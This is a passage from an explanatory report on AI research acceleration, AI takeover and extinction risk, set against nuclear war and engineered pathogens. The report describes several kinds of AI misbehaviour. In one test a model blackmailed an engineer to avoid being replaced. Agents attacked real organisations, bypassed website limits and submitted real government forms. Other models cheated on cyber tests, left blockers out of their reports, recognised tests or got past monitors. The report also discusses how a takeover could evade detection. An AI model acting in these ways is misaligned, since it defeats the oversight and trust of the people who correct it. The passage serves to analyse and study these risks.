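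Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. METR's work gives this some support, since Anthropic's unreleased models led METR to raise its estimate of the acceleration. Public measurements may therefore lag behind progress inside the companies.

Jack Clark forecasts that AI will probably be able to build its successor without people by the end of 2028. That would require much more than a continued doubling of the research pace. AI would have to choose good research directions and recover from its own mistakes over months of work. The results on judgement show little sign that it can choose good directions. But if Patel is right, weak results in 2026 reveal little about 2028, just as models' poor arithmetic in 2023 gave no indication of what they would do in mathematics three years later.

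### Telling a passing speed-up from a lasting one

Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on some index and then gained 30 in a single year. Three different processes could produce that result:

| Points gained | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A lasting but steady speed-up | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Continuing acceleration | 30 | 45 | 70 |

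Anthropic's acceleration is only about a year old, so its yearly totals cannot yet show whether it was a single leap, a catch-up with a rival, or the start of a lasting rise. A return to the old pace would suggest a leap or a catch-up. If the pace kept rising at several companies after they had all adopted the same training methods, catching up could no longer explain it.

Continuing acceleration would still not prove that the loop sustains itself, because companies keep adding chips and staff. A company is unlikely to stop adding them for an experiment, but it could hold one research group's staff and computing budget fixed for a year or two. If that group's algorithms improved faster with each new generation of AI, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Smaller improvements with each generation would mean that diminishing returns outweighed the gains from better AI.

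A company could measure AI's contribution by randomly assigning some teams last year's agents and comparing their results with those of teams using the newest ones. Repeating the comparison with each new generation would show whether the benefit was growing. The existing surveys can't do this, because their respondents have to imagine working without agents.

Companies could also publish how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. If this reduction kept accelerating without a matching rise in research spending, the acceleration would be hard to explain without AI's help. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are among the evidence the company redacted.

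## Whether humans would keep control

If AI research speeds up enough to produce a superintelligence, people might still keep control of it. The word "takeover" covers three separate questions. Would a superintelligence have goals that conflict with ours? Could it act on them despite human resistance? Would the result be extinction, or a disaster that people survived?

The philosopher John Hawthorne and co-authors analyse an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. The second premise covers both what the systems would aim at and what would happen to people afterwards. These are separate questions, because a machine could take control of the world and leave everyone alive. Evidence on one question is also little help in answering the others, since a test of how well an AI breaks into computers,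 for example, doesn't measure what it would do with them.

### Whether its goals would conflict with ours

The argument for conflict is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal (orthogonality) and that most goals would give it reasons to gain power (instrumental convergence). Critics object that both claims are about possible machines, but human survival depends on the ones people actually build. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini take this point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that developers' intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain what AI systems aim at. Similarly, most ways of putting car parts together produce something that doesn't drive, but factories build working cars because they follow a design rather than assembling parts at random.

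Developers cannot yet reliably inspect an AI system's goals. They reward behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different goals. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Developers may also reward the right thing and still get a goal that fails in new conditions. Another system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters, and picked up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters.

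Each system had learned a goal close to the one its developers wanted. The critics are therefore right that training constrains goals, but in both cases it didn't constrain them tightly enough. Both failures were harmless, and they don't show that a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would be deadly. That would depend on whether the goal gave it reasons to take power.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think a machine capable of threatening humanity would be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, and would seek ethical coherence when it did. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. These examples show that danger doesn't require moral reflection, but a superintelligence might still reflect more than those people did.

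Instrumental convergence was never a universal claim, since a system whose goal is to do nothing has no use for money or power. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the proposed subgoals one by one and found that only some plausibly help with a wide range of goals. But he assumed that a system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, so Goertzel's point counts against Gallow's negative results as much as against the original argument.

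The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might not want to improve itself, because it could not be sure that its improved successor would share its goals. Suppose a machine that wants to prove theorems expects to prove 1,000. If a successor could prove 5,000 but had only a one-in-ten chance of caring about theorems, building it would lower the expected number to 500. An AI that had not solved the alignment problem would have the same reason for caution as people do. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would secretly start an intelligence explosion by itself, but it offers no protection if companies make the improvements.

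The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build highly capable AI systems that have no goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks goals are too useful to leave out. He expects that developers will build systems that pursue goals, or that training on complex tasks will produce such systems without developers intending it. Companies now sell agents that plan and act over many hours, which supports his prediction about what developers want. But these agents may have no aims beyond the task they are given.

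According to a more theoretical argument, any sufficiently advanced AI must act as if it were maximising some quantity, because otherwise others could exploit it. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both disputed the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising. For example, a system could avoid this cycle by refusing any trade that returned it to something it had already paid to give up.

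Together, these objections refute the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly want power. There is still a serious possibility that it would, and how likely this is depends on what kind of system training produces in practice.

### What current systems do

In May 2025 The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* described a test in which Anthropic's model read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84 per cent of runs it threatened to leak an engineer's private information, even when it had information that its replacement would have similar values. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of self-preserving behaviour, but researchers wrote the scenario in which it occurred.

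For a while, evidence from outside such scenarios was reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Within eight months, AISI disclosed that during one of its own routine tests of hacking skills, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

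Anthropic published an account of milder behaviour on 9 October 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Claude models had submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. The websites affected included those of federal, state and local governments. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the cases to Claude persistently working around obstacles when it should have stopped. In one case, a model submitted a real government form when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy.

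Persistence is a weak form of what the power-seeking argument describes. The models treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing a task. They did not try to keep any access for later use, as a system seeking power would have done. Anthropic likewise wrote that Claude had never deliberately tried to escape its test environment in the more serious break-ins the company disclosed earlier in the year.

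One of the October cases doesn't fit even the weak form. While practising on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone it could not have seen. Anthropic thinks the model was inventing example content and did not intend to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did no damage, but Anthropic took 72 days to notice what the model had done. For human control, this delay is more worrying than the tip, because people cannot correct a model's actions until they notice them.

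OpenAI's alignment results for its newest models are mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it got past monitors more often than its predecessor.

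Good test results are hard to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios because its responses had often mentioned that it was in a test, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous. A safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 10 per cent of the time. If no dangerous model recognises the test, a model that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test nine times in ten and always behave well when they do. A model that passes then has a 48 per cent chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 50 per cent chance before the test.

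A model that recognises a test would not necessarily behave worse elsewhere, and a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can behave worse because of that belief. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, after its own incident, AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. An agent that attacks a real organisation because it thinks the target is imaginary has made a factual error. Better models might make fewer such errors, but they would not necessarily lose an unintended goal.

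The broadest assessment of these dangers comes from two rounds of reports by Anthropic, both of which METR reviewed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". A later Anthropic risk report, covering its models as of July 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed with that rating as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the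 public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR's agreement therefore offers limited reassurance, because a finding that one model is too weak to cause a catastrophe does not apply to stronger models.

### Whether it could act against resistance

Bales and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems might gain power. They might be far more capable than people, there might be vast numbers of them working together, or people might hand power over because the systems are useful, as armies might do with drones. In that last case, the systems would face no resistance at first, and people would have to take the power back.

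The clearest recent evidence about ability concerns hacking. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help. The network's designers had hardened it and had not deliberately left a way in. Only that April, the institute had first seen a model complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while an older model failed every time. The newest model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent, which would still be alarming.

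Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. It makes the result more relevant to a superintelligence than a memorised trick would be.

The test left out much of what would make a takeover difficult. Automatic protection software was running, but no security team watched the network or responded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error gave the models more initial internal access than the institute intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the models had one narrow objective. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in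 AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

An active defence matters because a system trying to take over would have to avoid detection repeatedly. If it needed 30 break-ins and had a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice in each, it would get through all 30 unnoticed about 4 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance in each, that figure would rise to 97 per cent. Present systems could therefore be dangerous at hacking and still have little chance of a takeover, but a fairly small gain in reliability could change that.

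Hacking is also only one of the skills a takeover requires. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They would have to get much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AISI's result is mainly evidence about gaining access, and doesn't show whether a model could keep control of the systems it had taken for months while people tried to remove it.

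A superintelligence would by definition far exceed people at almost all of these skills. It might still lose a struggle for control, since people would start with the power stations, the armies and the chips, and perhaps with other AI systems on their side. But the weaknesses of today's models are not evidence that it would lose.

### Whether loss of control would mean extinction

The most detailed sceptical study of extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and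 then tried to disprove it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether one would try, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.

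Pathogens came closer to threatening extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach that, but people would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach every isolated community. The team could not rule out this scenario.

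Heating the climate was the pathway that most threatened the team's hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying that this "does present a true extinction threat", although it was unclear what part AI would play. The team also noted that an attacker could combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

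In all these scenarios, the AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the necessary physical systems, keep running without people to maintain it, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed. The team concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail, but thought somebody might plausibly build one that did, perhaps unintentionally.

Extinction is more likely if the four requirements for it tend to be met together. If they were independent and an AI had a 10 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all four only once in 10,000 cases. But a superintelligence would probably be good at persuasion, hacking and designing machines to replace its human maintainers, so it would tend to meet those three requirements together. Most of the remaining doubt would be about its aims.

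The RAND team's assumptions about the physical world fit near-term AI better than superintelligence. The team pointed out that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down, and it thought spreading a pathogen would take either human help or capable, widely available robots. A superintelligence that understood this could wait until it had the robots. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

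*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND's study should have started with whether an AI could take control, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The observatory also objects that RAND's researchers considered only three methods, while a superintelligence could look for others.

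One commenter answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete strategy. The request is reasonable, because a claim about extinction can't be tested if it relies on methods nobody can imagine. One possible example is waste heat from industry, which could kill people without any weapon. Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as people use. If industry under an AI's control started from today's energy use and expanded it by 5 per cent a year, with fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, after about 180 years it would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would become too hot for people well before then.

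In that example the AI never aims at extinction. RAND's researchers concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing as long as people can notice the danger and intervene, but after a complete loss of control they could not. However, the example makes extinction easier only by assuming that a takeover has already succeeded. Takeover is the hard part, and whether an AI could achieve it belongs to the earlier question about ability.

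RAND's study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone would be very hard while people could still fight back, but much weaker evidence about what would follow a takeover. Human survival would then depend on the superintelligence's goals. It might keep people alive, since feeding them would take few of its resources, and Christiano thinks people might survive.

### What present systems reveal about a superintelligence

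People who think the evidence applies to a superintelligence point out that companies may well build one with methods descended from today's. Theorists warned that training by reward would produce systems that pursue the reward in unintended ways, as researchers now see, and the problem has persisted as models have improved. On this view, present failures are early examples of the same fault, and studying them is useful because people can still correct the systems involved. Anthropic, for instance, cut off live internet access for all its internal tests in response to its October findings.

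Klainerman, a sceptic, rejects such extrapolation. Present systems get better at objectives that people give them, and he thinks standard measures of intelligence miss abilities such as choosing worthwhile goals. If he is right, a machine that formed its own ambitions would differ in kind from today's AI. But the power-seeking argument doesn't require a machine to choose its own goals, and the boat that went round in circles was pursuing an objective that people had given it.

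MIRI's researchers and others who fear the worst distrust only the reassuring evidence, since a system might behave well just because it is weak. Observing the theorem-proving machine described earlier, however many times, would not reveal the danger while the machine was still too weak to try disabling its off switch.

Bad behaviour is better evidence of how well a model's training worked than good behaviour is. If a model works around restrictions, its training did not fully succeed, whatever happens at higher levels of ability. Good behaviour may be the result of good training, lack of ability or awareness of being tested, and METR's review attributes it mostly to lack of ability. Even bad behaviour is limited evidence about later models, though, because a fix for a fault in today's models may also work on them.

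The faster AI improves, the less this evidence also applies to the newest models. METR published its review about three months after the date covered by Anthropic's risk assessment. If AI doubled in capability every two years, the newest models would be about 9 per cent more capable than those in the assessment by the time the review came out, and most of the findings would probably still apply. If it doubled every month, they would be eight times as capable.

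## How the danger compares with nuclear war and engineered pathogens

Even if nobody can rule out a loss of control, people still have to decide how much attention it deserves relative to other dangers. People usually compare it with nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which they already recognise as threats to whole societies.

### Why people name the three together

The best-known comparison is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.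 The signatories also include experts on pandemics and nuclear disarmament, and more than 100 professors of AI.

The sentence mentions extinction only in connection with AI, and it doesn't say that the three dangers are equally likely or what anyone should do about them. A person could sign it whether they put the risk from AI at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He said most people had ignored pandemics until COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before people were caught unprepared by AI. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had worked together to reduce. Both comparisons give reasons to prepare for AI, but neither shows that AI is as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war.

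### The three dangers side by side

The table compares a large nuclear war, a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, and an unstoppable superintelligence with the wrong goals.

| | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogen | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the harm happens | Blast, fire and fallout, then perhaps years of cold and famine | Disease, then perhaps failures of food, water and power supplies | Machines take control, then attack people or use up what they need to live |
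| Possible deaths | Hundreds of millions at once, perhaps billions from famine | Millions to billions; experts dispute whether it could kill everyone | Anywhere from none to everyone |
| Could survivors rebuild? | Probably | Probably, unless the pathogen also ruined crops and ecosystems | Only if the machines let them |
| Who could cause it | Nine states | States and skilled laboratories, perhaps small groups later | A few companies or states, perhaps more later |
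| Evidence | Two bombed cities, weapons tests, climate models | Past pandemics, laboratory research, old weapons programmes | Theory and the behaviour of weaker systems |
| Track record | Two attacks in 1945, none since | Many natural pandemics, none known to come from an engineered pathogen | None |

A superintelligence differs from nuclear war and engineered pathogens mainly because it could respond to what people do. Soot from a nuclear war would eventually fall out of the sky whatever the survivors did. A virus can evolve, but it cannot learn that somebody is working on a vaccine and try to stop them. People could defend themselves against soot or a virus by trial and error, but that might not work against an opponent cleverer than they are. Unlike nuclear warheads, however, a superintelligence does not currently exist.

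Even for nuclear war, the oldest of the three dangers, the track record is short and therefore weak evidence of the risk. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance of an attack had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of going that long without one. The record is therefore consistent with a very small yearly risk, but also with one high enough to make an attack more likely than not within two decades.

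### Nuclear war

The worst predictions concern nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of extinction risks, cites a leading estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

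In the larger scenario, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Crop production falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the model's 6.7 billion people have no food. This would be by far the worst disaster in history, but roughly a billion people would survive. RAND's researchers also found no plausible way to kill everyone with nuclear weapons.

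The death toll of the smaller war depends heavily on how people respond. In Xia and colleagues' worst case for India and Pakistan, 500 warheads produce 47 million tonnes of soot, and about 2.5 billion people starve if countries stop trading food. They also calculate that there would still be enough food for everyone if people shared it evenly across the world, wasted nothing and ate all the crops they now feed to animals. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but even some of it would save many lives.

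Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, 2018) reports simulations of the fires after a war between India and Pakistan. Most of the simulated soot stayed low enough for weather to remove it, and no nuclear winter followed. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to how each group models the soot and the kind of fire a bombed city would produce. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) uses another model, in which the soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

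Reisner works at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt nuclear winter, while those at universities and civilian agencies have tended to predict it. The laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack cannot credibly threaten to attack. That is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show that their fire models are wrong. The Los Alamos result also covers only a regional war, so it doesn't directly refute the figure of five billion for a much larger one.

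*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by a committee of the American National Academies, reviewed the evidence without choosing between the groups. The committee found large uncertainties at every step, from how many weapons countries would fire to how cities burn and how societies would cope. It thought countries would probably use about half of their arsenals, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use all of them. The largest war it proposes for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' scenario. According to Ross, a United Nations panel will publish an assessment in 2027.

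Resolving the dispute could change the expected number of deaths by billions, but it would change the chance of extinction much less, because many people survive even in the worst of these estimates.

Countries are removing the limits on their nuclear arsenals. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The total has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. China now has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

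New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals are now under no binding limits for the first time in decades. In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreement for the third time in a row.

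On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons. A companion article, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the same three countries have held talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

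The United States and Russia still follow several Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. They warn each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for sending urgent messages. China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and almost none with the United States.

### Engineered pathogens

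Natural diseases have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to ending the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. By one estimate, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached. Few diseases do both, partly because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread.

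Humanity's long survival is also evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, that puts the risk of extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century.

Neither argument applies to an engineered pathogen. A designer could combine properties that rarely occur together in nature, and our ancestors' survival is not evidence that we would survive organisms that did not exist in their time. States have run large biological weapons programmes before, and the cheaper and easier the technology becomes, the fewer resources an attacker needs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect groups that want a global catastrophe to be rare, but they cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and tried to make an anthrax weapon.

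In 2024 a group of leading biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which have no natural counterpart. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The biologists thought it would probably escape the predators that limit ordinary bacteria and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They called for a halt to research aimed at creating one, because of a possible risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

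Mirror bacteria would weaken one of the best reasons to expect survivors. RAND's researchers thought people would isolate themselves from a deadly pandemic. Isolation works if the disease spreads from person to person, but it would work less well against an organism that lived in soil and water and killed crops. However, the warning about mirror bacteria is a prediction about an organism nobody had made, so its dangers are almost as untested as those of a superintelligence.

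AI could make engineered pathogens more dangerous by helping people who lack the training to make them. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such people significant help. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI for a series of laboratory tasks, while others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the whole series, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

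The trial suggests that answering questions about biology is much easier for AI than helping a beginner complete practical work. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The trial also tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old, so it is poor evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do, or how much they would help somebody who already has laboratory skills.

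### What forecasters expected

Nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented disaster from past frequencies, so all estimates depend on judgement. The best-known are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 6 from all causes combined. Ord meant these figures only to show the right order of magnitude. Thorstad has argued that the figure for engineered pandemics is too high, and other researchers have called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

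The largest attempt to improve on one person's judgement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on the dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts were meant to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, with money to reward accuracy. The participants debated in teams and could earn rewards for persuading one another, so the organisers hoped their views would converge.

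For the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for 2100, next to Ord's figures:

| | Ord: existential catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Superforecasters: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
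| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |

According to the organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from all causes. The median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe.

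Ord's figures are not strictly comparable with the others. They cover the century from 2020 and include permanent ruin as well as extinction, so they should be somewhat higher. The pathogen forecasts are also weaker than the rest, because participants answered those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, and only seven specialists in biological risk completed the later survey.

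Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, found that months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, who disagreed most about AI. Karger also asked why the experts' much higher estimates had so little effect on the superforecasters. Perhaps the two groups started with different general beliefs about how often alarming predictions come true, which no argument about AI in particular would change.

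Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers scored 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had considered 2.3 per cent likely and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

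These errors could greatly affect the long-term forecasts. As an invented example, suppose a superforecaster thought in 2022 that there was a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 3.8 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. Multiplying the two gives 0.38 per cent, the group's actual median. If recent progress raised the first probability to 90 per cent and the second stayed the same, the result would be 3.4 per cent, slightly above the experts' median. A superforecaster who mainly doubted that superintelligence would kill everyone would have less reason to change their forecast.

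The results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than assuming that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, including risk from AI.

AI researchers are worried but divided. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a survey of 2,778 people who had published AI research. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The median answer was therefore below 10 per cent under one wording and at least 10 per cent under another. Well-founded estimates should not depend this much on wording, so the exact figures are not very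 reliable.

Christiano's estimates are much more recent than the survey or the tournament, but they concern AI takeover, not extinction.

### How the ranking depends on the measure

The superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

Over a shorter period, the forecast risk of catastrophe from nuclear war exceeded that from AI by even more. In 2022 the superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.5 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and AI a 0.01 per cent chance. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so these chances imply at least 4 million expected deaths from nuclear war and 80,000 from AI. The experts' figure for AI was 0.35 per cent, which implies at least 2.8 million expected deaths, still fewer than from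 nuclear war. On these forecasts, nuclear war was a higher priority than AI for preventing deaths this decade, but a lower one for preventing extinction this century.

More recent estimates could remove this difference. Christiano puts the chance of a loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. If more than one in 300 such events killed everyone, AI would account for over 4 million expected deaths before the end of the decade and overtake nuclear war by that measure too. Someone who accepts his estimate can therefore put AI first without caring about future generations. For someone who still believes the forecasts of 2022, the choice depends largely on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

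Engineered pathogens show the same effect. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe from them was 80 times as likely as extinction, while the experts put it at only three times. The groups therefore disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, and even more about how likely it was to cause extinction.

### How the dangers affect one another

These comparisons treat the dangers as separate, but they can overlap. If a superintelligence killed people with a pathogen, as in one of RAND's scenarios, a forecaster could count the disaster under AI, pathogens or both. Adding the separate estimates can therefore exaggerate the total risk.

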